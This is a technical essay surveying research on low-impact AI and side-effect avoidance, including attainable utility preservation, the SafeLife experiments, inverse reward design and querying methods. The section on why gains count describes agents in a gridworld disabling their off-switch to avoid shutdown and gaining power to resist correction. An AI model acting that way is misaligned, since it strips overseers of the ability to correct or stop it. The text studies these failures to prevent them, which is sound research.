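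Turner's theory is that people feel an impact when they change their beliefs about how well they can get what they want. A reader suggested in the comments on *Attainable Utility Theory* that this was close to a tautology. Turner agreed, but replied that almost all earlier writing on impact had started from vases and changes in the state of the world, without acknowledging that people want an AI to leave them able to get what they want.

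The definition still excludes some things that people might call impact. A taxi driver who hears the next destination changes route, but neither gains nor loses anything if all destinations pay equally well. Another commenter imagined an alien planet that nobody can affect, where joy and suffering cancel out. The commenter thought that learning of its destruction would feel like a big deal, even though the destruction would change neither the total value nor anyone's options. Turner replied that it would feel like learning a new fact. This disagreement is hard to settle because each side is reporting a feeling.

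### Stars, keys and particles

Suppose something jumbles stars that nobody will ever reach. The state of the universe changes enormously, but the change makes no difference to us. Someone who wants to keep measuring distances between states can reply that the distance should give these stars no weight. This is consistent with the Lipschitz argument, which requires only that the distance be large where value could change a lot.

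Ricardo Meneghin defended state distance in the comments on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*. He argued that real agents compare states using an internal representation, not complete physical descriptions of the universe. An agent's representation gives no weight to the air it displaces as it moves, because the air doesn't affect its utility. But if humans are important enough to the agent's plans that it might harm them, the representation has to give them a lot of weight. Distance in this representation would then be a useful impact measure "for free".

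This may work for people who could obstruct the agent, but less well for the vase. The delivery robot's specified reward doesn't depend on the vase, so the robot has little reason to represent the vase's condition. A designer could add the vase to the representation, but only by thinking of it in advance.

A designer also can't easily tell which changes to ignore without considering what people can do. Kaj Sotala, commenting on TurnTrout's post, compared a pile of money fifty steps away with one on the moon. Moving the money to the moon matters a great deal to its owner, but moving it on to Alpha Centauri, about 100 million times as far away, doesn't, because it was already out of reach. A measure of distance between states can match these judgements if it treats all unreachable places alike, but the designer has to know what the owner can reach to construct it.

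Turner also lists changes that are physically small but matter a lot, such as losing one's keys, failing a critical test or being locked in a room. A better distance measure can cover each of these. It could place "keys in pocket" far from "keys down the drain", just as it could count one changed digit in an account number as a large change. But somebody has to find all the small changes that matter, and there may be as many of them as there are kinds of object to avoid breaking.

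Attainable utility accounts for the importance of the keys without a separate entry for them. Suppose a person wants to be inside their flat, which is two steps away with the keys and twenty steps away if they have to fetch a locksmith. With a discount factor of 0.9, getting inside is worth $0.9^2 = 0.81$ with the keys and $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$ without them. Losing the keys also makes every other goal that requires being in the flat harder to achieve. The calculation requires a list of goals and a model of what follows from losing the keys, but nobody has to judge in advance how much keys matter.

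Turner's third argument concerns whether our sense of impact depends on knowing what the world is made of. Turner predicts that a $20,000 bonus would feel equally important to you whether you had no idea what anything consists of or had your present knowledge of physics. If impact were a function of the state as one describes it, and that function changed with the description, then confusion about the description should cause confusion about impact.

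A defender can answer that the distance function need not change. A commenter called jollybard pointed out that words like "cat" and "vase" keep their meaning when somebody learns about particles, because the old description can be translated into the new one. A distance that counts broken vases has the same value before and after a physics course. The bonus is therefore a problem only if the designer recalculates the distance from the most detailed description available, such as the positions of particles.

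Turner has a second half to this argument. People who take physics very seriously sometimes conclude that love or other valuable things cannot exist, since there are only particles. Turner recalls such a crisis, during which it was unclear what was a big deal. If impact depended on a fixed description of the state, this feeling should not have changed, whereas a person who doubts that anything has value will also be unsure whether there is any utility to attain. But the defender of state distance has a similar explanation. The Lipschitz constant $L$ states how much a change could matter, so a person who doubts all value will be unsure of $L$ as well. (John Wentworth raised a related difficulty for Turner's own view, that people's utility may attach to variables in their model of the world that correspond to nothing real.)

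The keys example is the strongest argument against state distance, because it shows how much work the designer would have to do to choose a good distance. The stars example rules out crude distances, and the physics argument rules out very little. Turner anticipated the reply that one could weight the states people can reach by how much people care about those states, and called this attainable utility theory "with extra steps". The two positions are similar at this point, but the designer still has to supply a distance for one and a set of goals for the other.

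In the comments, Daniel Filan questioned the approach of analysing what the English word "impact" means. Filan suggested designing a low-impact AI by starting from situations in which an AI might do damage and looking for what they have in common. Turner answered that the order was mostly a matter of how the ideas were presented, and that intuitions about impact had turned out to be clear and had led to the behaviour one would want from such an AI. Turner also worried that people who argue from test cases may disagree about what the agent should do because they secretly want it to solve different problems.

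### Attainable utility preservation

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) presents the method as part of a repeated process. Designers specify a reward, the agent optimises it, the designers correct the mistakes they notice, and the agent optimises the corrected reward. A correction is useless if the agent has already made the right goal unattainable, for example by breaking expensive factory equipment. The agent should therefore preserve its ability to pursue the true reward.

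The designer supplies a set of $n$ auxiliary rewards. For each one, let $Q_i(s, a)$ be the optimal action value, which is the return the agent could earn on auxiliary reward $i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then did as well as possible at that reward. Let $\varnothing$ be the action of doing nothing. The penalty is

$$\text{Penalty}(s, a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| Q_i(s, a) - Q_i(s, \varnothing) \right|$$

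The agent only needs to know how well it could do on each auxiliary reward. It can learn these values separately, so it never has to pursue those rewards while it does its job.

Multiplying an auxiliary reward by 100 doesn't change which policy is best for it, but would multiply its share of the penalty by 100. Turner therefore divides the penalty by the agent's total ability to earn the auxiliary rewards after doing nothing:

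$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s, a) = R_{\text{spec}}(s, a) - \lambda \, \frac{\text{Penalty}(s, a)}{\sum_i Q_i(s, \varnothing)}$$

This version requires positive auxiliary rewards. Another option is to divide by the penalty for a mild reference action. *Understanding Recent Impact Measures* (Barnett, 2019) describes Turner's suggestion of a device that uses a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip, so that the designer can measure impact in paperclips.

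Suppose there is one auxiliary reward, which equals 1 when the agent reaches a certain goal, and the discount rate is 0.9. The goal is two steps away. If we start counting after the action, a goal $k$ steps away is worth $0.9^k$.

| Action | Steps to the goal afterwards | Attainable utility | Penalty | Penalty after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| Take a reversible step away | 3 | 0.729 | 0.081 | 0.10 |
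| Take a step towards it | 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Do something irreversible that rules it out | – | 0 | 0.81 | 1 |

The penalty for the irreversible action is ten times the penalty for the step away. Raising the discount rate to 0.996 sharpens the contrast, because the scaled penalty for a reversible step falls to about 0.004 while the penalty for the irreversible action stays at 1. In Turner's experiments, low discount rates led to large penalties for ordinary movement, because the auxiliary values then depended heavily on the agent's immediate surroundings.

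Suppose that one of the delivery robot's ten equally valuable auxiliary goals is to put flowers in the vase, and that the other nine do not involve it. Breaking the vase then carries a scaled penalty of 0.1 before multiplying by $\lambda$. If movement carried no penalty, the robot would take the long route when $\lambda$ is above 20. But at a discount rate of 0.9, each step changes the attainable utilities by about a tenth, so with $\lambda$ at 25 the six steps of the long route add a penalty of about 15. The route is worth only 4, so the robot stays where it is. At a discount rate of 0.996, the same six steps add a penalty of only about 0.6, and the long route scores 3.4 against about 3.1 for the short one. The designer never had to estimate $v$, but how large $\lambda$ must be now depends on the share of auxiliary goals that involve the vase.

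### Why gains count as well as losses

AUP penalises an agent for getting better or worse at its auxiliary goals, whereas relative reachability ignores gains. Penalising gains seems odd at first, since nobody minds an agent getting better at doing what people actually want.

Turner penalizes gains in attainable utility as well as losses because the designers must also remain able to correct the agent. Suppose the designers are about to switch the robot off, and it can prevent this by disabling the switch. If it does nothing, its attainable utility will be 0. If it disables the switch, it can still reach a goal two steps away, so its attainable utility will be 0.81. A penalty on losses alone would be zero, because the robot has only gained, but a penalty on the absolute difference would be 0.81. The same penalty discourages the robot from switching itself off when the designers had no plan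 to do so, because that would reduce its attainable utility from 0.81 to 0.

An agent's gain in ability can also come at other people's expense. In a comment on Barnett's explainer, Turner described two ways people could become unable to get what they want. The agent might make the right goal much harder to achieve, or it might gain so much power that nobody can correct it. A penalty on losses in the agent's own ability addresses the first but can fail to prevent the second.

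Turner tested this in Correction, a small gridworld in which an off-switch ends the episode unless the agent disables it within two steps. The agent can reach its goal only by disabling the switch. A planning agent with the full AUP penalty left the switch alone. An agent penalised only for losing the ability to achieve goals disabled it, as did one with a relative reachability penalty.

A version of AUP that learned by trial and error also disabled the switch at ordinary penalty weights, because it compared acting with doing nothing for just one step. Suppose the auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays on, and the discount rate is 0.996. Staying on forever is worth 250. An agent that does nothing now can still disable the switch at the next step, which is worth 249, so the penalty is 1 instead of 250. The planning agent avoided this error by working out what would happen if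 it kept doing nothing for several steps.

A penalty that counts gains in ability as well as losses applies even when a robot repairs a machine or finds a useful tool, because these make it better able to achieve many goals. The choice of whether to count gains can also interact with the baseline. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* describes an agent that compared the world with one in which it had never acted. When its penalty covered all differences in reachability, the agent took a vase off a conveyor belt and then put it back to break. It did not do this when the penalty covered only decreases.

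### From a bound on states to a bound on value

Turner describes the AUP penalty as a distance between states. Each state gets a list of coordinates, one for each auxiliary reward, and each coordinate records how well the agent could do at that reward from there. The penalty is the sum of the differences in the coordinates. Two states that differ only in the arrangement of unreachable stars have the same coordinates and are a distance of zero apart, as long as no auxiliary reward depends on the arrangement. Losing the keys moves the agent a long way in this space. (If each auxiliary reward is for reaching one particular state, and only losses count, the measure becomes relative reachability.)

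With an ordinary distance between states, the designer has to assume that utility changes by at most $L$ per unit. Here the assumption holds automatically for every reward in the auxiliary set. A sum of absolute differences is at least as large as any one of them, so if the true reward belongs to the set, then

$$\left| Q_{\text{true}}(s, a) - Q_{\text{true}}(s, \varnothing) \right| \le \text{Penalty}(s, a)$$

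A limit of 0.1 on the unscaled penalty would allow either reversible step in the table above and rule out the irreversible action. If the goal in the table were the true one, no permitted action could change its attainable value by more than 0.1.

The true reward is unlikely to be in the set, but a similar one may be. Suppose some auxiliary reward differs from it by at most $\epsilon$ at every step. The return of any policy then differs by at most $\epsilon + \gamma\epsilon + \gamma^2\epsilon + \dots = \epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ between the two rewards, and so does the best return. This error can arise once when the agent acts and once when it does nothing, so

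$$\left| Q_{\text{true}}(s, a) - Q_{\text{true}}(s, \varnothing) \right| \le \text{Penalty}(s, a) + \frac{2\epsilon}{1 - \gamma}$$

If $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the extra term is 0.2 when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 2 when $\gamma$ is 0.99. A closer match is therefore needed for the same guarantee when the agent plans further ahead.

For rewards that resemble nothing in the auxiliary set, the designer has to rely on how the environment works. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* proves a limit on how much a reversible action can lower attainable value, and the same proof limits how much it can raise it. If two states are one step apart in each direction and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the attainable value of any reward between 0 and 1 differs between them by at most 1 out of a possible 10. AUP therefore penalizes easily reversible actions only slightly, whichever rewards the designer picks. The limit does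 not apply to irreversible actions, which may affect the true reward without affecting any auxiliary one.

Turner hopes this rarely happens. Hiking makes it harder to reach an airport quickly, and spilled paint interferes with every goal that requires a clean floor. If abilities tend to rise and fall together, an agent that preserves some of them will probably preserve the one that matters. Turner created auxiliary reward functions by giving each state a random reward between 0 and 1, and tested the method in several small gridworlds. In the box-pushing gridworld, five of these functions were enough to keep the agent from wedging the box in a corner, whereas we would expect it to need an enormous number if abilities were unrelated.

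The planning agent with the full AUP penalty got the best outcome in all five of Turner's environments, while an ordinary learner failed in three. But Turner concluded that relative reachability would also pass all five if it used AUP's baseline and counted gains as well as losses. The tests therefore support that baseline and the counting of gains more than they support measuring utility instead of reachability. AUP's practical advantage is that it needs one value function for each auxiliary reward, whereas relative reachability needs a number for each pair of states.

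### The SafeLife experiment

In 2020, Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Prasad Tadepalli tried the method in SafeLife, a set of environments based on Conway's Game of Life. Each cell of a large grid is alive or dead, and the number of live neighbours determines whether it changes. The agent walks through the grid and can create or destroy cells next to it. It can also disturb a moving pattern by approaching, because the eight cells around the agent do not change on their own. The SafeLife environments had billions of states, compared with dozens in the earlier gridworlds.

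The specified reward was for creating grey cells in marked places or removing red ones. It did not depend on the green cells, which stood for whatever else people care about. To score side effects, the researchers measured the Wasserstein distance between the final arrangement of green cells and the arrangement that would have arisen without the agent. Zero was a perfect score, and disturbing one green pattern typically added about 4.

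Random rewards for billions of separate states would have been very hard to learn from. Instead, the researchers let the agent act at random for 100,000 steps and trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input, to reduce each observation to a single number. That number was the only auxiliary reward, and they did not design it to relate to green cells. They trained a second network for a million steps to estimate how well the agent could do at this reward. They then trained the agent on its task for 3.9 million steps, while raising the penalty weight from 0.001 to 0.1.

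The main comparison was with an agent trained on the specified reward alone using PPO, a standard learning algorithm. A third agent also used PPO but was penalized for each cell that differed from its initial value, a simple measure of the distance between states. The table compares these agents on four tasks. Most results are averages over five random seeds for each of several sets of eight environments.

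| Task | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward compared with PPO's | Penalty on changed cells, compared with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | 28% | Higher | Also few side effects, less reward |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same | Far fewer side effects, less reward |
| Create grey cells among more green ones | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, less reward |
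| Create grey cells while others appear at random | 39% | 11% higher | Usually no reward at all |

The penalty on changed cells limited side effects well in the first three tasks, where nothing important moved by itself. It failed in the fourth because yellow cells kept appearing whatever the agent did, and the agent wandered erratically. An AUP agent could move a crate and put it back later with little penalty, so it consistently earned more reward.

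*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* also reports tests of DQN, another standard algorithm, and of a simpler auxiliary reward, a random weighted sum of the pixels in a shrunken image. DQN did extremely poorly on the fourth task. The random sum cut side effects on that task by 48% compared with PPO and matched AUP's reward, but it helped only slightly on the other tasks. The autoencoder therefore seems to have helped, although it was given no information about the task.

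AUP did less well under several conditions. It performed poorly with four or eight auxiliary rewards, although additional rewards had helped in the small gridworlds, and the researchers could not explain why. Compressing observations to more than one number usually led to more side effects, apparently because the resulting rewards were harder to learn. With a single number, the agent earned less reward as the number of environments increased. When the penalty weight was too high, the agent stopped moving. It could also cause damage while still learning.

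In a later comparison of settings on the first task, the default version had just over half of PPO's side effects and earned 98% of its reward, a smaller improvement than in the main test. The researchers had adjusted their settings on that task before using them on the others, and they mostly tested agents in the same environments the agents had trained in. When every episode used a new environment, a version that compressed observations to 16 numbers still greatly reduced side effects without losing reward.

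The researchers decided that the arrangement of green cells was what mattered in SafeLife, and scored the agent by how far it had changed that arrangement. Because this score is a distance between states, SafeLife doesn't show which account of impact is right. It does show that preserving a single, almost arbitrary ability can protect something the designers care about but did not mention. The researchers suspected that destroying patterns reduces an agent's ability to achieve many goals at once, so a drop in its ability to achieve almost any one of them can serve as a warning.

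### Knowing what people want

In a comment on TurnTrout's post, Issa Rice objected that an AI would need a detailed understanding of human values, and of the concepts people use, to tell whether an action has a high impact on people. That seems harder than measuring a change of state. Without such an understanding, the AI would either do nothing or make many mistakes. If researchers had already made enough progress on teaching AI what people value, Rice could not see what attainable utility would add.

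Matthew Barnett replied that errors in a utility function matter less when an agent only preserves its ability to pursue that utility than when it maximises it. Maximising a slightly wrong utility could cause a catastrophe, but an agent that preserves its ability to pursue a slightly wrong utility might still preserve its ability to pursue the right one, as Turner's results with random rewards had suggested. Impact measures would then need some progress on learning values, but less than a full solution.

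Turner agreed with Barnett and added that the most promising approach would not need to learn values. Attainable utility theory describes why people find things important, but an agent doesn't have to compute that directly. Turner asked Rice why an AI with a goal would have an incentive to harm people, and whether it would have the same incentive to harm the robots that care about pebbles. The suggested answer is yes, because the AI would take resources and resist correction no matter who was in its way. An agent with no incentive to gain power would leave both humans and the robots able to pursue their own goals.

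This reply covers harms that come from seeking power, but it helps less with harms that matter only because of what particular people value. The robot that plays loud music all night gains no power and may remain just as good at every auxiliary goal. The penalty would reflect the neighbours' lost sleep only if some auxiliary reward depended on it. Turner suggests choosing auxiliary rewards that are somewhat relevant to the setting, for example by first training a factory robot to handle vases, clean and make widgets. The robot would then avoid damaging vases, making messes and interfering with equipment. Choosing such rewards is easier than listing every bad effect, but it still relies on knowledge of what people in a factory want.

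Preserving the agent's ability to achieve goals also may not preserve people's ability to achieve theirs. A commenter on Barnett's post read AUP as keeping as many goals as possible attainable, in the hope that the human goal would be among them. Turner replied that this would not be enough, because a thief who steals a television could easily return it, but the owner may be unable to make the thief do so. Penalizing gains in the agent's ability helps if stealing makes the agent more powerful, but it helps less if the agent gains nothing from the television and could return it but never does.

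Barnett also quotes a more general criticism by Rohin Shah, who doubted that an AUP agent could do anything useful. Shah thought it hard for any impact measure to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophic plan and still let the AI do useful things. Turner, commenting on the post, agreed that these three aims were about right. In the later reply about the stolen television, Turner said it was a mistake to have introduced AUP with the set of all possible utilities, because the point was for the agent to neither gain nor lose power. For instance, an AI could make paperclips while incurring a penalty for becoming more or less able to make them. This version needs no knowledge of human values, but it would not protect the vase, because a robot that breaks a vase is still just as good at delivering boxes.

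## The case for reasoning about the unknown reward directly

If protecting the vase requires some information about what the owner wants, a designer could give the robot that information directly, as a probability distribution over possible true rewards. On this view, an impact penalty is a crude substitute for beliefs about the reward. A penalty of 3 for breaking the vase leads to the same choice as a belief that the vase is worth 3 on average, but the penalty stays at 3 whatever the robot learns about the owner.

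Uncertainty alone does not make such an agent careful. If $v$ is equally likely to be +5 or -5, the vase is worth 0 on average, so the long route averages 4. The short route is worth 6, so an agent that maximises expected value breaks the vase. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) points out that maximising expected reward under a distribution over rewards is the same as maximising the average reward function. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that maximising the mean "is not enough" when the variance is large, and recommends conservative behaviour or human review in safety-critical settings.

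Caution must therefore come from worst-case reasoning, a belief that the present state is good, or the prospect of learning more. Worst-case reasoning results in an impact penalty again if the designer measures losses from the baseline. The other two can justify the detour on expected value alone.

### When expected value favours the long route

If $v$ is +5 with probability $p$ and −5 otherwise, the average value of the vase is $5p - 5(1-p) = 10p - 5$. When $p$ is above 0.7, this is more than the 2 points lost on the detour.

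Suppose $p$ is 0.5 but the owner will reveal $v$ after the delivery. If the agent can then remove an unwanted vase without losing reward, an intact vase is worth 2.5, as in the argument for reversibility. The long route is then worth 6.5, compared with 6 for the short route. This advantage disappears if removing the vase reduces the reward by more than 1.

The two reasons for caution can work together. The table shows how large $p$ must be if the owner may never reveal $v$.

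| Chance that the owner reveals v | The long route is better if p is above |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.7 |
| 50% | 0.6 |
| 80% | 0.5 |
| 100% | 0.4 |

For example, if $p$ is 0.6 and the owner has a 50% chance of revealing $v$, the intact vase is worth 3 on average when they reveal $v$ and 1 when they don't. Keeping it adds 2 overall, which exactly makes up for the detour.

### Evidence that the present state is good

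*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) formalises the idea that the present state is good. In its model, the true reward depends only on the outcome. The paper compares two agents that know nothing about what the designer wants. The first also knows nothing about its environment. For instance, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network will probably fall over, leaving the world about as valuable as before. The second knows its environment perfectly and maximises a reward unrelated to the true one. It may make the world unrecognisable and almost worthless to people.

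Marklund and colleagues study situations in which the second outcome is much worse than the first. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed reward for outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information. They assume the gap between the two outcomes rather than derive it, but the assumption fits the view of Amodei's team that the status quo may reflect human preferences. Their result is a reason to distrust large, arbitrary changes, but it gives little guidance on whether an agent should avoid breaking a particular vase.

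*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* looks for evidence about the particular vase in the fact that it is still standing. The method assumes that Alice acted in the room for some time before the robot arrived, and that her reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights $\theta$. She usually takes actions that lead to a higher total reward, but sometimes makes mistakes. The robot sees only the state $s_0$ that she left behind, so it adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have led there:

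$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{histories ending in } s_0} p(\text{history} \mid \theta)$$

The algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), searches for the weights that best explain $s_0$, given a prior over the weights. In each round, it computes how to change the weights to make each possible history more likely, then averages these changes. Histories that are more probable given $s_0$ count more in the average. The robot then maximises the inferred reward plus $\lambda$ times the specified one.

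Suppose Alice once crossed the delivery room and had the same two routes to choose from, worth 6 and $4 + v$ to her. In this model of her behaviour, the probability that she left the vase intact is

$$\frac{e^{4+v}}{e^{4+v} + e^{6}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{2-v}}$$

This is about 0.95 if $v$ is +5 and 0.0009 if $v$ is -5. A robot that starts with equal odds and finds the vase standing should therefore conclude that $v$ is +5 with probability 0.999, far above the 0.7 it needs. But if Alice never had a reason to walk near the vase, it would be standing in either case, so the robot learns nothing about $v$ and takes the short route.

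The researchers compared RLSP with a penalty on changed features and with relative reachability, tuning the weight $\lambda$ for each method. They assumed that the robot knew Alice's starting state.

| Test | Specified reward only | Penalty on changed features | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Avoid a vase and a moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
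| Collect apples without an instruction | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Keep the train supplied with batteries, as instructed | Succeeds | Only with a small weight | Only with a small weight | Succeeds |
| Keep the train supplied without an instruction | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Avoid a vase far from Alice's path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The penalty on changed features led the robot to break the moving train to keep it in one place. In the battery test, both penalties discouraged the robot from using up a battery. RLSP inferred from the missing battery and the running train that Alice wanted the train to run. It can therefore lead a robot to make helpful changes as well as avoid harmful ones, but a robot that infers its own tasks may perform them instead of the one Alice set.

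RLSP broke the distant vase because Alice would never have walked near it from her known starting point. The robot avoided the vase when it was less certain about the past and considered every possible starting state, because some of those histories gave Alice a chance to break it.

RLSP also needs an estimate of how long Alice has been acting. If the estimate is too short, the robot infers little. If it is too long, the robot still learns what to avoid but underestimates how much Alice wants things done. If it assumes she took 100 steps to collect two apples, it will infer that she hardly cares about apples. The method also assumes that people produced the features they like. People need the oxygen in the air, but they did not put it there, so RLSP would not infer that they want it.

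### Treating the specified reward as evidence

Inverse reward design, the method of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, treats the specified reward as evidence about the true one. It assumes that the designer chose a reward that leads to good behaviour in the environments they had in mind. If $\tilde{w}$ are the specified weights and $\tilde{\phi}$ the average features of the behaviour they produce in those environments, the probability that the true weights are $w$ is

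$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}) \propto \frac{e^{\beta\, w \cdot \tilde{\phi}}}{Z(w)}\, P(w)$$

Here $P(w)$ is the prior, $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards, and $Z(w)$ accounts for the other rewards the designer could have written.

If the designer tested the delivery robot only in rooms without vases, any weight on vases would have produced the same behaviour, so the missing weight is no evidence about $v$ and the robot keeps its prior. The missing weight would be evidence if the test room had contained a vase and the designer had chosen between a reward that sends the robot through the vase and one that sends it around. If the designer kept the first reward, then with $\beta = 1$ and equal prior odds, the probability that $v$ is +5 would be only about 5%.

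Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design on maps of dirt and grass, then added lava, which covered 5% of the test maps. An agent that took the specified reward literally could drive into the lava. An agent using inverse reward design reliably avoided the lava in simple maps where each terrain had its own feature. It also avoided the lava when it had only raw measurements and no lava feature. All methods did worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into one of the known terrains.

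The agent avoided lava because it planned for the worst of the rewards it considered likely, and worst-case planning needs a zero point. If every reward assigns a value of zero to the starting state, a very uncertain agent tends to stay where it is. Of the several zero points the researchers tried, assigning a value of zero to the average features from the training environment worked best in preliminary tests.

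*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) takes a related approach, discounting actions when the models in an ensemble, or a set of simulated human ratings, disagree about them. Unlike a penalty on all change, this discount can leave familiar, harmless changes alone. But a discount for uncertainty about final values could also need a suitable zero point.

### Acting before the owner reveals the reward

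*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) works out what an agent should do if it will learn the true reward later. The paper uses an assistance game, a model in which a person knows the reward and an agent tries to maximise it without knowing it at first. In the paper's version, the person reveals the whole reward at a random time, and the agent learns nothing about it before then. Once the agent knows the reward, it follows the best policy for that reward.

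Before that, the agent has to balance the average reward it earns now against its ability to earn whatever reward the person may reveal. Suppose the person reveals the reward with probability $q$ at each step. Turner and colleagues proved that the agent should then maximise

$$R'(s) = (1-q)\,\bar{R}(s) + q\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V_R^*(s)\big]$$

with a discount rate of $(1-q)\gamma$. Here $\bar{R}$ is the average of the possible rewards, and $V_R^*(s)$ is the best return the agent could earn from state $s$ if the true reward were $R$. Krakovna's future-task method is approximately the special case in which each possible reward is for reaching one particular state.

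The same problem can also take the form of a penalty:

$$\bar{R}(s_t) - \frac{q}{1-q}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V_R^*(s_t^{\varnothing}) - V_R^*(s_t)\big]$$

where $s_t^{\varnothing}$ is the state the agent would have been in after following a baseline policy, such as doing nothing. The penalty weight is the odds that the person reveals the reward at a given step. If that chance is 10%, the weight is 1/9.

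This formula resembles AUP, but it has no absolute value, so the agent gains by increasing its ability to pursue future goals. The baseline term is the same whatever the agent does, so it does not affect which policy is best. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may resist correction as it gains ability, but their model leaves this danger out because the agent's actions do not affect when the person reveals the reward.

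The paper states that the penalty weight grows without limit as $q$ approaches zero, but the weight is $q/(1-q)$, which approaches zero. A limit of zero fits the paper's main theorem, under which an agent that never expects to learn the reward can do no better than maximise the average.

Suppose the vase is worth +0.5 or -0.5 at every step, with equal odds, and the discount rate is 0.9. An intact vase is then worth +5 or -5 in total, as before. Keeping it adds 2.5 if the owner reveals its value at once, but less if the owner does so later. The gain covers the 2 points lost on the detour only if $q$ is above about 0.44. If the discount rate is 0.99 and the totals are the same, $q$ only has to be above about 0.04. An agent that discounts the future heavily therefore has little reason to keep the vase when the owner may take a long time to decide.

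Turner and colleagues used this model to evaluate AUP in two small gridworlds. They assumed the agent receives the true reward after 10 of 20 steps, and scored it by the reward earned up to then plus the best it could earn afterwards. In the box-pushing world, the AUP agent beat an agent without a penalty on 780 of 1,000 random rewards, with an average lead of 15.6. In a world where a person paces back and forth, it won on only 493, with an average lead of 1.2. The researchers could not explain the difference.

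The researchers also tested a reward of 1 for being at the goal and -2 for the side effect. AUP led by 472 in the first world and 495 in the second. When they reversed the signs, making the side effect desirable, AUP trailed by only 2 and 20. The penalty therefore protected the agent's ability to pursue both a goal and its opposite. The random rewards are weaker evidence, because they were drawn from the same distribution as AUP's auxiliary rewards. The researchers also did not prove that AUP solves the assistance game.

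### Asking the owner

An agent may not have to wait for the user to reveal the reward. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) studies an agent that may ask one question before it acts. The agent may change a feature it is unsure about only with the user's permission. It first rules out asking about features that no optimal route would change, whatever the user allowed. It then picks the question that minimises its maximum regret, which is the most by which another question could have turned out better.

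In the running example, suppose the robot is unsure whether it may break the vase or open a closed door. Breaking the vase would let it take the route worth 6 instead of 4, and opening the door would let it take one worth 7. If it asks about the vase, it may miss the door's gain of 3. If it asks about the door, it can miss at most the vase's gain of 2, so it asks about the door. The choice depends on how much permission would help the task, not on how much the owner would lose, because the robot leaves both features alone unless it is told it may change them.

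Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 trials on grids with ten carpets that the user might want to keep clean. Their algorithm found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, in less time. A greedy method did nearly as well when the question could cover only a few carpets, but fell behind as that number grew. Their later paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), covers agents that start without a known safe route. The agent tries to find one, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible.

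More recently, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, combined questions with a person's earlier demonstrations, which they use to identify the features the person neglected. Someone who teaches a robot to carry coffee may keep it away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to people. The robot keeps what it learned about the laptop, discards what it inferred about people, and asks the person to choose between two movements that differ in their distance from people. It also explains what it is unsure about. In simulations with a robot arm, starting from the demonstrations in this way improved on standard preference learning by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, this use of demonstrations and the explanations each improved the learned reward, and they worked better together.

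However, agents do not necessarily learn to ask. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) trained tool-using agents on examples of actions to avoid, then gave them tasks where it was unclear which contact the user meant. None of the trained versions learned to ask.

### Learning from feedback and from other people's values

If nobody knows in advance which side effects matter, the agent can learn this after deployment. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) train a model to predict a penalty from feedback, then have the agent plan again. The task comes first, but the user allows some slack, the amount of task reward the agent may give up to avoid side effects. The delivery robot needs a slack of 2 to take the long route.

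The researchers tested several kinds of feedback in a box-pushing task, where the agent could dirty a rug, and in a driving task, where it could splash pedestrians. Correcting the agent's actions required the fewest samples. Strict approval or disapproval of randomly chosen actions also reduced side effects considerably with 500 samples. Demonstrations were less reliable because they gave no information about situations the demonstrator never entered. A person can also help by rearranging the environment, such as by moving the rug.

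A follow-up, *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), chooses different kinds of feedback for different regions of the state space. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrects a specified reward instead of learning a new one. When researchers made the penalty for critical cases in a pandemic simulator 20 times too small, repairing the reward took less data than learning one from scratch.

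Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, whose agent adds other people's value to its own reward, quote Amodei's team: "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." Besides the average of the values that others might have, they consider the worst case and an average that ignores any improvement on the starting state. If $v$ is equally likely to be +5 or -5 and the robot gives the owner's value the same weight as its own reward, the results are:

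| What the robot adds to its own reward | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's average value | 6 | 4 |
| Owner's worst-case value | 6 | -1 |
| Owner's average value, ignoring improvements | 3.5 | 4 |

Only the last version protects the vase. It gives no credit for removing an unwanted vase but still counts the loss of a wanted one, which lowers the short route's score by 2.5. The vase gains the same amount of value when the owner will reveal $v$ later, although here the robot never learns $v$.

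### When plain caution is safer than a wrong belief

Advocates of penalties can reply that a wrong prior or a misread signal may do more harm than plain caution. The RLSP agent broke the distant vase that the agents with either penalty left intact, because it treated the lack of evidence about the vase as a reason not to care about it. Inverse reward design can go wrong similarly. If the designer failed to notice a broken vase during testing, the robot in the earlier calculation would become about 95% sure that the owner didn't want the vase.

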